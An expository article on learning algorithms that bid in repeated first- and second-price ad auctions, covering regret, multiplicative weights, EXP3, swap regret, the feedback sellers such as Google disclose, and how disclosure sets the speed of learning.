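# Learning agents bidding in repeated auctions

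## Repeated auctions, learning bidders and regret

A repeated auction is a long run of auctions in which the same bidders compete for the same kind of item under the same rules. Online advertising is the largest example. When someone opens a web page or types a search, a platform auctions off the advertising space, and the same advertisers can meet in such auctions many times a second. Nobody could choose those bids by hand, so an advertiser enters a few parameters into a website and a software agent does the bidding, adjusting its bids as results come in. Google's *About Smart Bidding* describes one such product, which sets a bid in each auction to pursue the advertiser's goal, such as more sales. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports millions of unique bids per second across campaigns.

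Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study a simplified version of this in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. Each user enters a single number into their agent, called their value, which is the most they would pay for the item. The agent then bids in a long sequence of auctions for identical items. The user's value stays the same throughout, and winning ten items is worth ten times as much as winning one. Bids come in small steps, such as whole cents, the agent never bids above the value entered, and ties are broken at random.

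Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, defend the assumption of persistent values for advertising because several auctions take place every second, while an advertiser's value holds steady for perhaps a day or a week. Describing an advertiser by a single number is arguably a bigger simplification than assuming that number persists, since Google's product also accepts goals such as a target cost per acquisition. Bidders with such goals need separate treatment, which comes later.

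### Two formats and what the textbook predicts

The highest bidder wins in both standard formats. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, and the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. A winner with value $v$ who pays $p$ has a payoff of $v - p$, and everyone else gets zero. So a bidder with value 1 who bids 0.4 against a highest competing bid of 0.3 earns 0.6 under first-price rules and 0.7 under second-price rules.

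In a second-price auction, bidding truthfully, meaning bidding one's value, is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. The winner pays the highest competing bid. If that bid is below the bidder's value, a truthful bid wins, and any other winning bid would pay the same price. If it is above the bidder's value, a truthful bid loses, and winning would cost more than the item is worth to the bidder. When everyone bids truthfully, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest value, which is the second-price outcome.

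A bidder who bids its full value in a first-price auction earns nothing even if it wins. To profit, bidders have to shade their bids, meaning bid below their value, and how far depends on what they expect the others to bid. The textbook case assumes that all bidders know each other's values. If two bidders have values of 1 and 0.5, the weaker one can bid up to 0.5 without risking a loss, so the stronger one bids just above 0.5 and wins. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bid.

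Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) explain in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that there are other equilibria. The price can be anywhere between the two values if the weaker bidder bids above its own value and expects to lose. If nobody bids above their own value, the only possible equilibrium price is 0.5. So the first-price auction should also produce the second-price outcome.

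Advertising platforms long preferred second-price auctions because truthful bidding made them easy to use and analyse. In *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) note a broad shift to first-price auctions, including Google Ad Manager's switch in March 2019, in an industry worth $129 billion that year in the United States alone. On the textbook account, the switch should make little difference in equilibrium when everyone knows every bidder's value, but that account does not explain how bidders who start out uninformed would reach equilibrium.

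### Regret

An agent in a real auction does not know its competitors' values, and it may not know how many competitors it has. It needs a standard of success that it can apply without that knowledge, and the usual one is regret. Write $b_t$ for the agent's bid in auction $t$, $m_t$ for the highest competing bid, and $u(b, m)$ for the payoff from bidding $b$ against $m$. After $T$ auctions the agent's regret is

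$$R_T = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, m_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, m_t).$$

The first sum is what the best fixed bid would have earned, and the second is what the agent earned. For example, suppose an agent with value 1 takes part in four first-price auctions and can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in each, and the highest competing bids are 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Bidding 0.4 every time would have won three auctions and earned 1.8. Bidding 0.6 every time would have won all four and earned 1.6. If the agent bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, it earned 1.0, and its regret is 0.8, or 0.2 per auction.

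A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose regret per auction goes to zero as the number of auctions grows. The benchmark is one fixed bid, so an agent can have no regret and still miss gains from varying its bids. The comparison also holds competitors' past bids fixed, although a rival that was itself learning might have bid differently if the agent had bid 0.4 every time. This matters little for one small bidder in a large market, but much more when two agents are learning from each other. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treats no regret as a kind of lower bound on rationality, which a fully rational bidder who always responded optimally would satisfy, as do much simpler bidders.

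The obvious learning rule is to make whichever bid has the best record so far. This rule, called follow the leader, works very well when payoffs come from a fixed distribution. It can fail completely when they do not, and Hartline shows that the same is true of every deterministic rule. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action can make that action pay 0 and every other action pay 1, so the learner earns nothing. The learner picks at least one action in no more than half the rounds, and playing that action every round would have earned an average of at least 0.5, so regret is at least 0.5 per round. The learner therefore has to randomize to keep regret low against such an opponent.

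### Multiplicative weights

The best-known randomized rule is multiplicative weights. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, count it among the ideas that machine learning, optimization and game theory each discovered separately. For a bidding agent it runs as follows:

1. Give every possible bid a weight of 1.
2. Choose a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
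3. After the auction, work out what each possible bid earned or would have earned.
4. Multiply each bid's weight by $1 + \eta \times$ (that payoff), where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. Return to step 2.

The example is again a first-price auction, in which the bidder has a value of 1 and can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The highest competing bid is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5.

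| Bid | Result against 0.3 | Payoff | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | loses | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | wins, pays 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | wins, pays 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.34 |

The update to each weight is the same whichever bid the agent made. One auction changes the weights little, but the factors compound. If the competing bid stays at 0.3, the probability of bidding 0.4 reaches about 0.66 after ten auctions and 0.83 after twenty, while the probability of bidding 0.2 falls below half a percent. If the competing bid were 0.7, all three bids would lose and have zero payoff, so no weight would change.

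A common variant, Hedge, multiplies by $e^{\eta \times \text{payoff}}$ instead. In the example this gives nearly the same numbers (0.28, 0.38 and 0.34), and the results of Kolumbus and Nisan hold for both versions.

How well does the rule do? For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $k$ possible bids, Arora and colleagues prove that its expected total payoff is at least

$$(1 - \eta) \times (\text{total of the best fixed bid}) \; - \; \frac{\ln k}{\eta}.$$

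This holds for every sequence of competing bids, including one that a hostile opponent picks. A high learning rate makes the agent overreact to noise, which increases the first term. A low rate keeps the agent close to its initial equal weights for a long time, which increases the second. Hartline balances the two by setting $\eta = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, which keeps regret per auction below $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. With 100 possible bids, this limit is about 0.043 after ten thousand auctions and 0.0043 after a million. The learning rate for the million-auction case is about 0.002, far below the 0.5 of the worked example, so an agent tuned this way shifts its bids very gradually.

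### Learning from one's own payoff alone

Step 3 assumes that the agent can work out the payoff of bids it did not make. It can if it learns the highest competing bid, but sellers differ in what they disclose. At worst, the agent learns only its own payoff. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays out.

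Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted multiplicative weights to this case. Their algorithm, EXP3, fills in the missing payoffs with estimates. The estimate for the bid it made is the payoff divided by the probability of choosing that bid, and the estimate for every other bid is zero. The weights then grow exponentially with the estimates, as in Hedge.

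Dividing by the probability inflates the payoff of the bid the agent made, but it makes the estimate correct on average. In the worked example, an agent that chose 0.4 with probability one third would record a payoff of 1.8 instead of 0.6. It would record 1.8 only on the third of occasions when it made that bid, and zero otherwise, so the average is 0.6. In general, a bid with probability $p$ and true payoff $x$ has an expected estimate of $p \times (x/p) + (1-p) \times 0 = x$. Without the division, a bid would look bad merely because the agent rarely made it.

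The estimates are right on average but noisy. A payoff of 0.6 from a bid chosen with probability 0.01 counts as 0.6/0.01 = 60. EXP3 limits this noise by reserving a small share $\gamma$ of its probability for choosing uniformly among all $k$ bids, so that no bid's probability falls below $\gamma/k$. This forced exploration also keeps EXP3 trying bids that did poorly early on, in case their payoffs improve.

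An agent with less information learns more slowly. Auer and colleagues bound the total regret of EXP3, with a suitable $\gamma$, by $2.63\sqrt{T k \ln k}$. For 100 bids and a million auctions, that is about 0.056 per auction, thirteen times the bound for multiplicative weights with full information. Most of the gap comes from the factor $\sqrt{k}$. Auer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can remove this factor in general, since for any algorithm there are payoffs that force a regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$. However, their slot machines have unrelated payoffs, while the payoffs of different bids in an auction are related. An agent that lost with a bid of 0.4 knows that 0.2 would also have lost, and an algorithm can use this information.

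### Mean-based algorithms

Many theorems about learning bidders cover a whole family of algorithms at once. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the family that matters most here, mean-based algorithms. Roughly, these almost never make a bid whose past record is clearly worse than another's. A bid's record is the total it would have earned if the agent had made it in every round so far. An algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, whenever one bid's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, the algorithm makes the worse bid with probability at most $\gamma$. It is mean-based if $\gamma$ can shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

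Multiplicative weights (also called Hedge) qualifies, as do common variants of EXP3 and follow the perturbed leader, which adds a random amount to each bid's total and picks the bid with the highest result. In Hedge, if two bids' totals differ by some gap, the weight of the lower-total bid is $e^{-\eta \times \text{gap}}$ times the weight of the other. Over a million auctions with $\eta = 0.002$, a gap of 1 percent of $T$ is 10,000, and the ratio of the weights is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion.

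Being mean-based and having no regret are separate properties. Follow the leader, for example, is mean-based but can have very high regret. Being mean-based is also not obviously desirable. A mean-based agent judges bids by their totals over its entire history, so it can keep choosing a bid that did very well in the first half of the run long after that bid has started losing money. An opponent who knows this can exploit it.

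### Swap regret

Ordinary regret asks whether one fixed bid would have beaten the agent's whole record. Swap regret looks at each bid separately. It takes the auctions in which the agent bid 0.4 and finds the bid that would have done best in just those auctions, then does the same for 0.6 and so on. With $\delta$ standing for any rule that assigns a substitute to each bid,

$$R_T^{\text{swap}} = \max_{\delta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u(\delta(b_t), m_t) - u(b_t, m_t) \big].$$

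An agent can have no regret against the best fixed bid and still have positive swap regret. Suppose a bidder with value 1 takes part in ten first-price auctions. In five of them it bids 0.4 against a highest competing bid of 0.1, and in the other five it bids 0.6 against 0.5. It earns 3 + 2 = 5. The best fixed bids, 0.2 and 0.6, would each have earned only 4, so its regret is negative. But if it had bid 0.2 every time it bid 0.4, it would still have won those auctions and earned 6 in total. Its swap regret is therefore 1, or 0.1 per auction. The agent already bid lower in the auctions with weaker competition, but it could have bid lower still.

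Any no-regret algorithm can be used to build one without swap regret. Hartline presents the construction, by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each possible bid. The copy for 0.4, for example, learns whether some other bid would do better when the agent bids 0.4. Each copy proposes its own probabilities over all the bids. The agent then finds overall probabilities such that, if it picks a copy according to them and draws a bid from that copy's probabilities, each bid is as likely to be drawn as its own copy is to be picked. Such probabilities always exist. Since each copy has little regret over the auctions where its bid is used, no substitution can gain much. The agent learns more slowly, with a bound of $2\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$ per auction instead of $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$.

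### What joint play approaches

So far the competing bids could come from any source. When they come from other learning agents, the two kinds of regret correspond to two kinds of equilibrium. Both equilibria are defined using a joint distribution of bids. One can picture a mediator who draws everyone's bids from this distribution and tells each bidder only its own.

The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no bidder would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making one fixed bid. It is a correlated equilibrium if no bidder would do better on average by changing its bid in response to the mediator's advice, for example by bidding 0.2 whenever the advice is 0.4. The second condition is stricter, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the bids independently.

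To connect these equilibria to learning, suppose the mediator picks one of the $T$ past auctions at random and tells every bidder to repeat its bid from that auction. A bidder's average gain from switching to the best fixed bid then equals its regret per auction, and its average gain from the best substitution rule equals its swap regret per auction. So if all the bidders run no-regret algorithms, their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If they also have no swap regret, it approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria.

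This applies to the record of bids as a whole, but individual bids may never settle down. Hartline gives the example of two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors who take turns playing the best reply to each other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. Each pair makes up a sixth of the record, and this distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

Even when the record settles, the theorem does not determine where in the set it ends up. In a second-price auction with values 1 and 0.5, if the stronger bidder always bids 1 and the weaker always bids 0.5, neither can improve, and the price is 0.5. If the weaker bidder always bids 0 instead, the price is 0, and the weaker bidder still cannot improve because winning would cost it 1. If bids above value are possible, the weaker bidder can also bid 1 while the stronger bids 0. The weaker bidder then wins and pays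 nothing, and the stronger has no profitable reply. All three are correlated equilibria, and neither bidder has any regret in any of them. In the first-price auction, a low price or a win by the weaker bidder can occur in a coarse correlated equilibrium but not in a correlated equilibrium.

The no-regret property alone does not ensure that learning algorithms avoid the stranger equilibria. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that for every coarse correlated equilibrium there are no-regret algorithms that lead to it. Each agent follows a schedule of bids fixed in advance, whose long-run frequencies match the equilibrium, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if another agent departs from the schedule. Such agents are contrived, and nobody expects an advertiser to use one. But because they are possible, predicting who wins and what the seller earns requires more specific facts about the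 agents, such as whether their algorithms are mean-based, their learning rates or the information they receive after each auction.

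## What a bidder can infer from winning and losing

In a first-price auction, an agent that knows its value $v$ can work out what any bid would have earned if it also knows the highest competing bid $m$. So what the agent can learn from an auction depends on how much the seller discloses about $m$. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity*, sort earlier research by three levels of disclosure:

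- Win/loss feedback: the agent learns only whether it won, and therefore its own payoff.
- Winning-bid feedback: the seller announces the winning bid to everyone. A loser then knows the highest competing bid, but the winner sees only its own bid.
- Minimum-bid feedback: after every auction, won or lost, the agent learns the lowest bid that would have won.

### One bid in two auctions

Suppose an agent values each item at 1 and bids 0.5 in two first-price auctions. The highest competing bid is 0.3 in the first, which the agent wins, and 0.7 in the second, which it loses.

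After the win, the agent knows that the competing bid was at most 0.5. Any higher bid would also have won, but 0.6 would have earned only 0.4 and 0.8 only 0.2. The agent does not know how much it overpaid, because a bid of 0.4 might have earned 0.6 or might have lost. Announcing the winning bid does not help, because that bid is the agent's own. Under minimum-bid feedback, the agent learns that any bid above 0.3 would have won. If bids come in steps of 0.01, it could have bid 0.31 and earned 0.69 instead of 0.5.

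An agent that learns only that it lost can infer only that every lower bid would have lost too. If it values the item at 1 and bid less than 0.6, a bid of 0.6 might have earned 0.4 or nothing. Once the seller announces that the winning bid was 0.7, the agent can work out what every possible bid would have earned. The best would have been 0.71, with a payoff of 0.29. After a loss, minimum-bid feedback adds nothing to what the agent learns from the winning bid.

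| Possible bid | Payoff against 0.3 | Feedback needed after winning with 0.5 | Payoff against 0.7 | Feedback needed after losing with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | minimum-bid | 0 | any |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | minimum-bid | 0 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 0 | any |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | any | 0 | winning-bid or minimum-bid |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | any | 0.2 | winning-bid or minimum-bid |

### Why low bids reveal more

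Under winning-bid feedback, a bid $b$ always reveals the payoff of every bid at or above $b$. If $b$ wins, any higher bid $b'$ would also have won and earned $v - b'$. If $b$ loses, the seller announces $m$, and the agent can compute the payoff of every bid. The agent learns the payoffs of bids below $b$ only if it loses.

Han, Zhou and Weissman (2020), in *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions*, build their algorithms on this one-sided rule. They point out that it holds for every value as well as every higher bid. An agent with a value of 1 can work out what a bid of 0.6 would have earned if its value had been 0.8, which is useful if its value changes between auctions.

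The rule makes low bids more informative than high ones. If the agent in the example had bid 0.2 both times, it would have lost both auctions and learned both competing bids, but it would have given up the 0.5 it earned in the first. A bid of zero reveals the most but earns nothing. Han and colleagues call this an informational version of the winner's curse, because the winner learns less. Their claim that a winner learns nothing about the highest competing bid is too strong, because their rule relies on the winner knowing that higher bids would also have won.

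One of their algorithms handles the trade-off by always making the lowest bid that could still be the best, given the evidence so far. Every other bid that could still be the best is higher, so the agent learns the payoffs of all of them at once.

Under win/loss feedback, an agent learns the payoffs of higher bids when it wins and of lower bids when it loses, so the only payoff it is sure to learn is that of its own bid. EXP3, the bandit version of multiplicative weights, uses only that payoff and divides it by the probability of choosing that bid. Under winning-bid feedback, an agent could update every bid at or above its own, dividing each payoff by the probability of having bid that amount or less. If it chooses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with equal probability, it is sure to learn the payoff of 0.6 every time, that of 0.4 two times in three, and that of 0.2 one time in three. The estimates for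 high bids are therefore much less noisy than in EXP3, and the next section shows how much faster the agent learns as a result.

### Estimating each bid's chance of winning

These inferences about past auctions hold however the competitors behaved. To use them for the next auction, the agent needs a reason to think the competition will be similar. Han and colleagues assume that the highest competing bids are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. They justify this by imagining one bidder in a large population whose behaviour is stable on average. The assumption is much less natural when two or three learning agents repeatedly bid against each other.

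Let $G(b)$ be the probability that the highest competing bid is at or below $b$, which, ties aside, is the chance that $b$ wins. The expected payoff of bidding $b$ is then

$$(v - b) \times G(b).$$

A higher bid wins more often but earns less from each win. The agent knows $v$ and $b$, so it needs to estimate only $G$.

Under minimum-bid feedback, the agent estimates $G(b)$ as the share of all past auctions that $b$ would have won. Under winning-bid feedback, it can compute the same share over the auctions in which it bid $b$ or less, because in those it always learns whether $b$ would have won.

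Suppose the agent bid 0.5 in 80 auctions, won 48 of them, and lost the other 32 to bids of 0.7. In 20 more auctions it bid 0.2 and lost every time, to 0.3 eight times, 0.45 five times and 0.7 seven times. A bid of 0.5 would have won 48 + 8 + 5 = 61 of the 100 auctions, so its estimated chance of winning is 0.61. To estimate the chance for a bid of 0.4, the agent can use only the 20 auctions in which it bid 0.2. A bid of 0.4 would have won eight of those, so its estimated chance is 0.4. If the agent values the item at 1, the expected payoffs are 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.305 for a bid of 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a bid of 0.4. The higher bid looks better, though the estimate for 0.4 uses only a fifth of the data.

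A bid of 0.4 would certainly have lost the 32 auctions that the agent lost with 0.5, but the agent does not know how 0.4 would have done in the 48 auctions that it won with 0.5. Adding only the losses to the estimate for 0.4 would cut it to 8 out of 52, or about 0.15, and make low bids look much worse than they are.

Han and colleagues found a valid way to use the high bids. The chance that 0.4 wins equals the chance that 0.5 wins minus the chance that the highest competing bid falls between the two. The agent can estimate the chance that 0.5 wins from all 100 auctions, which gives 0.61. It needs the 20 low bids to estimate the chance that the highest competing bid falls in the gap. This happened in 5 of those 20 auctions, or 0.25, so the estimated chance that 0.4 wins is 0.36. Only the 0.25 depends on the small sample, and it matters less when the two bids are close together, because competing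 bids rarely fall in a narrow gap.

With win/loss feedback alone, the agent would learn from the same 100 auctions that a bid of 0.5 won 60 percent of the time and a bid of 0.2 never won. It could conclude only that a bid of 0.4 probably had between a 0 and 60 percent chance of winning.

### Second-price auctions

The winner of a second-price auction learns the highest competing bid without any announcement, because that bid is the price. An agent that values the item at 1 and bids 0.5 against 0.3 pays 0.3 and earns 0.7, and it knows that any other bid above 0.3 would have earned the same. If the competing bid is 0.7 instead, the agent loses and learns only that lower bids would also have lost.

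In a second-price auction, an agent that sees only its own result and payment learns what every bid at or below its own would have earned, so it learns more by bidding higher. An agent that bids its full value learns the payoff of every bid it could sensibly make. It has little use for this knowledge, though, because bidding its full value is best whatever the competition, at least if it has no budget or return target.

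### Not knowing what the item is worth

So far the agent has known its own value. Han and colleagues assume that bidders learn their values from other sources before they bid. Wang and Jiang also give the bidder its value in advance, but they concede that learning it accurately is hard in practice.

An advertiser usually sees clicks and sales only from auctions it has won, because its ad is shown only when it wins. Suppose an ad has a 5 percent chance of leading to a sale worth 20, so showing it is worth 1 on average. After each win, the agent sees either 20 or, far more often, nothing. It should expect five sales in 100 wins, but three or seven would not be surprising, and would lead it to estimate the value at 0.6 or 1.4.

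Disclosing competing bids does not tell a losing bidder what the item was worth. The bidder may learn that 0.71 would have won, but not whether the item was worth that much. When only the winning bid is disclosed, an agent learns most about the competition by bidding low, but it learns about the value only by winning, which favors bidding high. In a second-price auction, a bidder does not need to know the competition, but it still needs to know the item's value to bid truthfully. Han and colleagues mention earlier work on second-price auctions in which the bidder can update its estimate of the value only after a win.

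### What Google discloses

Several advertising exchanges began moving to first-price auctions in 2017. Google completed its move at the end of 2019, according to Han and colleagues. Under the old format, Google let buyers on its exchange choose whether to share and receive bid data, and some chose not to. Google said the new format would require buyers to do both.

That rule was still in place in April 2026. According to Google's *Bid data sharing*, any bidder that submits a valid bid learns the minimum bid that would have won, whether it won or lost. The feature is on by default in all first-price auctions, and nobody can opt out. Wang and Jiang therefore put Google at the fullest of their three levels. They think the industry is moving the same way, partly because of Google's size, but this is their impression, and they do not survey the exchanges.

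Google sends feedback on bids to the companies that place them, which it divides into two groups. Authorized Buyers are ad-buying platforms connected to Google's exchange, including Google's own Google Ads and Display & Video 360. Open Bidders are outside exchanges and ad networks that bid in the same auction. According to Google's *request guide*, feedback on a bid comes with a later invitation to bid. A company that doesn't bid in an auction gets no feedback from it. Because the feedback goes to the platform, an advertiser that buys through one depends on the platform to use the information well.

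A bidder's information about competition can come partly from a model. Some publishers offer their space to a chain of other ad networks, an arrangement called mediation. *Improved yield through shared mediation information*, a help page for publishers, describes a plan, starting in October 2019, to send buyers random samples from a model of what those networks might have paid. An agent that treated the samples as actual competing bids would learn partly from the model's assumptions.

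Publishers see much more than bidders do. Google gives them a file of the individual bids on their space, with the buyers' names. When it introduced this file, Google blocked publishers from joining it to their other auction data, to keep them from connecting bids with individual web users.

In the same 2019 announcement, Google told buyers that the minimum bid to win would help them see when to bid higher for valuable space. It is just as useful for seeing when to bid lower. The agent in the example would learn that it needed more than 0.7 to win the second auction and could have won the first for 0.31.

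### The dispute over disclosure

Buyers need this information about the competition to shade their bids sensibly in first-price auctions. Wang and Jiang quote a 2018 report by the exchange AppNexus, which found that many large buyers had not yet adjusted their bidding to such auctions.

The economists Mohammad Akbarpour of Stanford and Shengwu Li of Harvard argued for disclosure in AdExchanger's *Auction Theory Ph.D.s Share Five Things*. Akbarpour said that bidders should at least be able to work out how likely each possible bid is to win, which is the function $G$ above. He added that publishing bid information makes it harder for an exchange to cheat. Li rejected the opposing argument, that a seller might trick poorly informed bidders into bidding more than they need to, saying that mature markets do not work that way. He compared advertising with stock exchanges, where traders get enough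 information to optimize in fine detail.

Li's argument is about where the market ends up, and sellers could still lose money in the meantime. AdExchanger reported that the makers of bid-shading algorithms were already advertising double-digit percentage cuts in the price of ad space. According to the help page on mediation, however, buyers bid more competitively when they know the minimum bid to win, which can raise publishers' income, but the page gives no figures. Google's tests found that first-price auctions had a neutral to positive effect on publishers' total revenue, but Google ran those tests before it introduced the new feedback, so they don't show the effect of disclosure.

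Revenue could rise or fall, since losers learn to raise their bids and winners learn to cut theirs. A later section covers simulations with learning bidders, which give some evidence on which effect is larger.

Buyers also have a reason to be wary of letting publishers see their bids. Google noted that in second-price auctions, publishers who saw prices well below the highest bids would often raise their floor, the minimum price they accept. This may be why some buyers had chosen not to share their bids, although Google does not give their reasons. In a first-price auction, a floor below the winning bid does not change that auction's price. But publishers can still use past bids to set future floors, and Li advised them to do so.

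### The US antitrust case

The minimum bid to win also came up in the US government's case against Google over its advertising technology. In April 2025, the court found that Google had illegally monopolized two of the markets involved. Among other remedies, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would have required Google to release the logic of its final auction as open-source software, with a standard interface for reporting the minimum bid to win. The court rejected the open-source auction in September 2026, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026), and the reporting requirement depended on that auction.

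The court did order other kinds of data sharing. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that Google's exchange must submit real-time bids to rival publisher ad servers, the software publishers use to choose which ad to show. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work. Real-time bids help publishers compare offers before a sale, but a learning bidder needs to know after it what would have won. AdExchanger reported that the two sides had since filed proposed final judgments and were still arguing over the terms.

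## How disclosure sets the speed of learning

The more an agent finds out about competing bids, the faster it can learn to bid well. To measure this effect, theorists study one bidder whose bids do not affect the competing bids. They ask how the regret of the best possible algorithm grows with the number of auctions, $T$, in the worst case their assumptions allow. Values and bids lie between 0 and 1, and most results are one of four growth rates.

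| Regret grows like | Total after a million auctions | Per auction | Auctions until the average is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 | 0.032 | 100 million |
| $T$ | a fixed share of a million | does not fall | never |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ auctions, however much the seller discloses. Suppose the expected payoffs of two bids differ by 0.001. A bidder needs about $1/0.001^2$, or a million, auctions to tell which is better. If it makes the wrong bid in a good share of them, it loses 0.001 each time, for a total on the order of 1,000, which is the square root of a million.

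### Known values and win/loss feedback

Consider first a bidder with one persistent value that it knows. A bandit algorithm such as EXP3 needs a finite list of bids, so the bidder limits itself to $K$ evenly spaced ones. This costs at most $1/K$ per auction, because rounding the best bid up to the next one on the list wins at least as often and costs at most $1/K$ more. A longer list reduces this loss but takes longer to explore. Total regret is about

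$$\frac{T}{K} + \sqrt{KT},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$ when $K = T^{1/3}$. For a million auctions, that means 100 bids and 10,000 for each term. The bound for EXP3 given earlier, 0.056 per auction with 100 bids, comes to 56,000 in total, so constants and logarithms matter here.

*Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) studies a bidder whose value changes between auctions and who learns each value before bidding. Regret now compares the bidder with the best fixed rule that assigns a bid to each value. If the bidder runs a separate bandit algorithm for each value, regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, because each copy learns from only a few auctions. But the bidder can work out what its bid would have earned at any other value, so it can use each auction to update its estimate for that bid at every value.

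Their algorithm keeps these records and adds to each bid's average payoff a bonus that shrinks as the bidder makes that bid more often, then makes the bid with the highest sum. If the competing bids are independent draws from one distribution, the algorithm's regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, even if an adversary picks the values. No algorithm has a better rate, even when the value is fixed. So in the worst case, using what a win or a loss reveals about other bids does not improve the rate.

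The result requires the bidder's value to be independent of the competing bids. If the same web users are valuable to every advertiser, high values will coincide with strong competition, so the bidder learns little from a win at one value about what would happen at another. Balseiro and colleagues acknowledge that with arbitrary correlation, a bidder can do no better than learn separately for each value.

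When an adversary picks the competing bids and the bidder's values are random, a method based on EXP3 achieves regret of order $T^{2/3}$ only if the bidder knows the distribution of its values in advance. Otherwise the method's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. The method divides a payoff by the probability of making that bid, averaged over all the values the bidder might have had. A bidder that doesn't know the distribution can estimate this average from past values, but a small error in the denominator can become a large error in the result, and those past values have already influenced the bidder's current probabilities.

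Schneider and Zimmert (2024), in *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions*, closed the gap. Their algorithm divides the run into blocks and freezes a copy of its bidding probabilities for each block. It estimates the average from values that were not used to compute that copy. This achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing the distribution of values in advance, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Huang and Huang (2024), in *High Probability Bound for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Unknown Context Distributions*, proved that the same algorithm achieves this rate with high probability as well as on average.

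*The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) gives the same slower rate, $T^{3/4}$, as the best possible in a harder case, where an adversary picks both the values and the competing bids.

### Known values and winning-bid feedback

Han and colleagues show that the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$ if the seller announces the winning bid and the competing bids are independent draws from one distribution. The simplest way to use the announcements does not achieve this rate. A bidder could bid zero in the first 10,000 of a million auctions, see every competing bid, and then use what it has learned to bid in the rest. It would give up as much as 10,000 while learning. Its estimates of each bid's chance of winning would be off by about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, which could cost another 10,000 over the remaining auctions,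 so the rate would still be $T^{2/3}$.

The algorithm learns while it bids, using the previous section's rule that a bid reveals the payoff of every higher bid and the fact that the best bid never falls as the value rises. Suppose a bid of 0.2 wins half the time and a bid of 0.4 wins 80 percent of the time. With a value of 0.6, the lower bid earns an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the higher bid earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a value of 1, the lower bid earns 0.40 and the higher bid earns 0.48. Raising the value favours the higher bid because each win is worth more and the higher bid wins more often. So if 0.2 is too low for a value of 0.8, it is also too low for a value of 1.

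The algorithm works as follows:

1. Round values and bids to a grid with steps of $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.001 for a million auctions. For each value, list every bid as a candidate.
2. When a value comes up, make the lowest bid still on its list.
3. Update the average payoff of that bid and all higher bids, at every value.
4. Go through the values from lowest to highest. From each list, drop any bid below the lowest candidate for the next lower value.
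5. From each list, also drop any bid whose average payoff is clearly below that of the best candidate. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{n'}$, where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of observations for the two bids. Return to step 2.

Step 4 ensures that the lowest candidate never falls as the value rises. Every auction at a low value therefore provides an observation of every bid still listed for higher values. As a result, the list for a value can already be short when that value first comes up.

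With $n$ observations, the bids still on a list are within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best. Summing this gap over $T$ auctions gives about $2\sqrt{T}$, or about 2,000 for a million auctions. Very low values get fewer observations from other auctions, but Han and colleagues prove that this adds only a logarithmic factor when the values are random draws.

However, the proof needs very wide margins. With the proof's constants and a million auctions, the algorithm would make its lowest bid in at least the first 27,000 auctions, because no difference in payoff could exceed the margin. The regret bound is about 4.9 million, more than all the items could be worth. The theorem establishes how regret grows in very long runs, but a bidder with a million auctions would need narrower margins than the proof allows.

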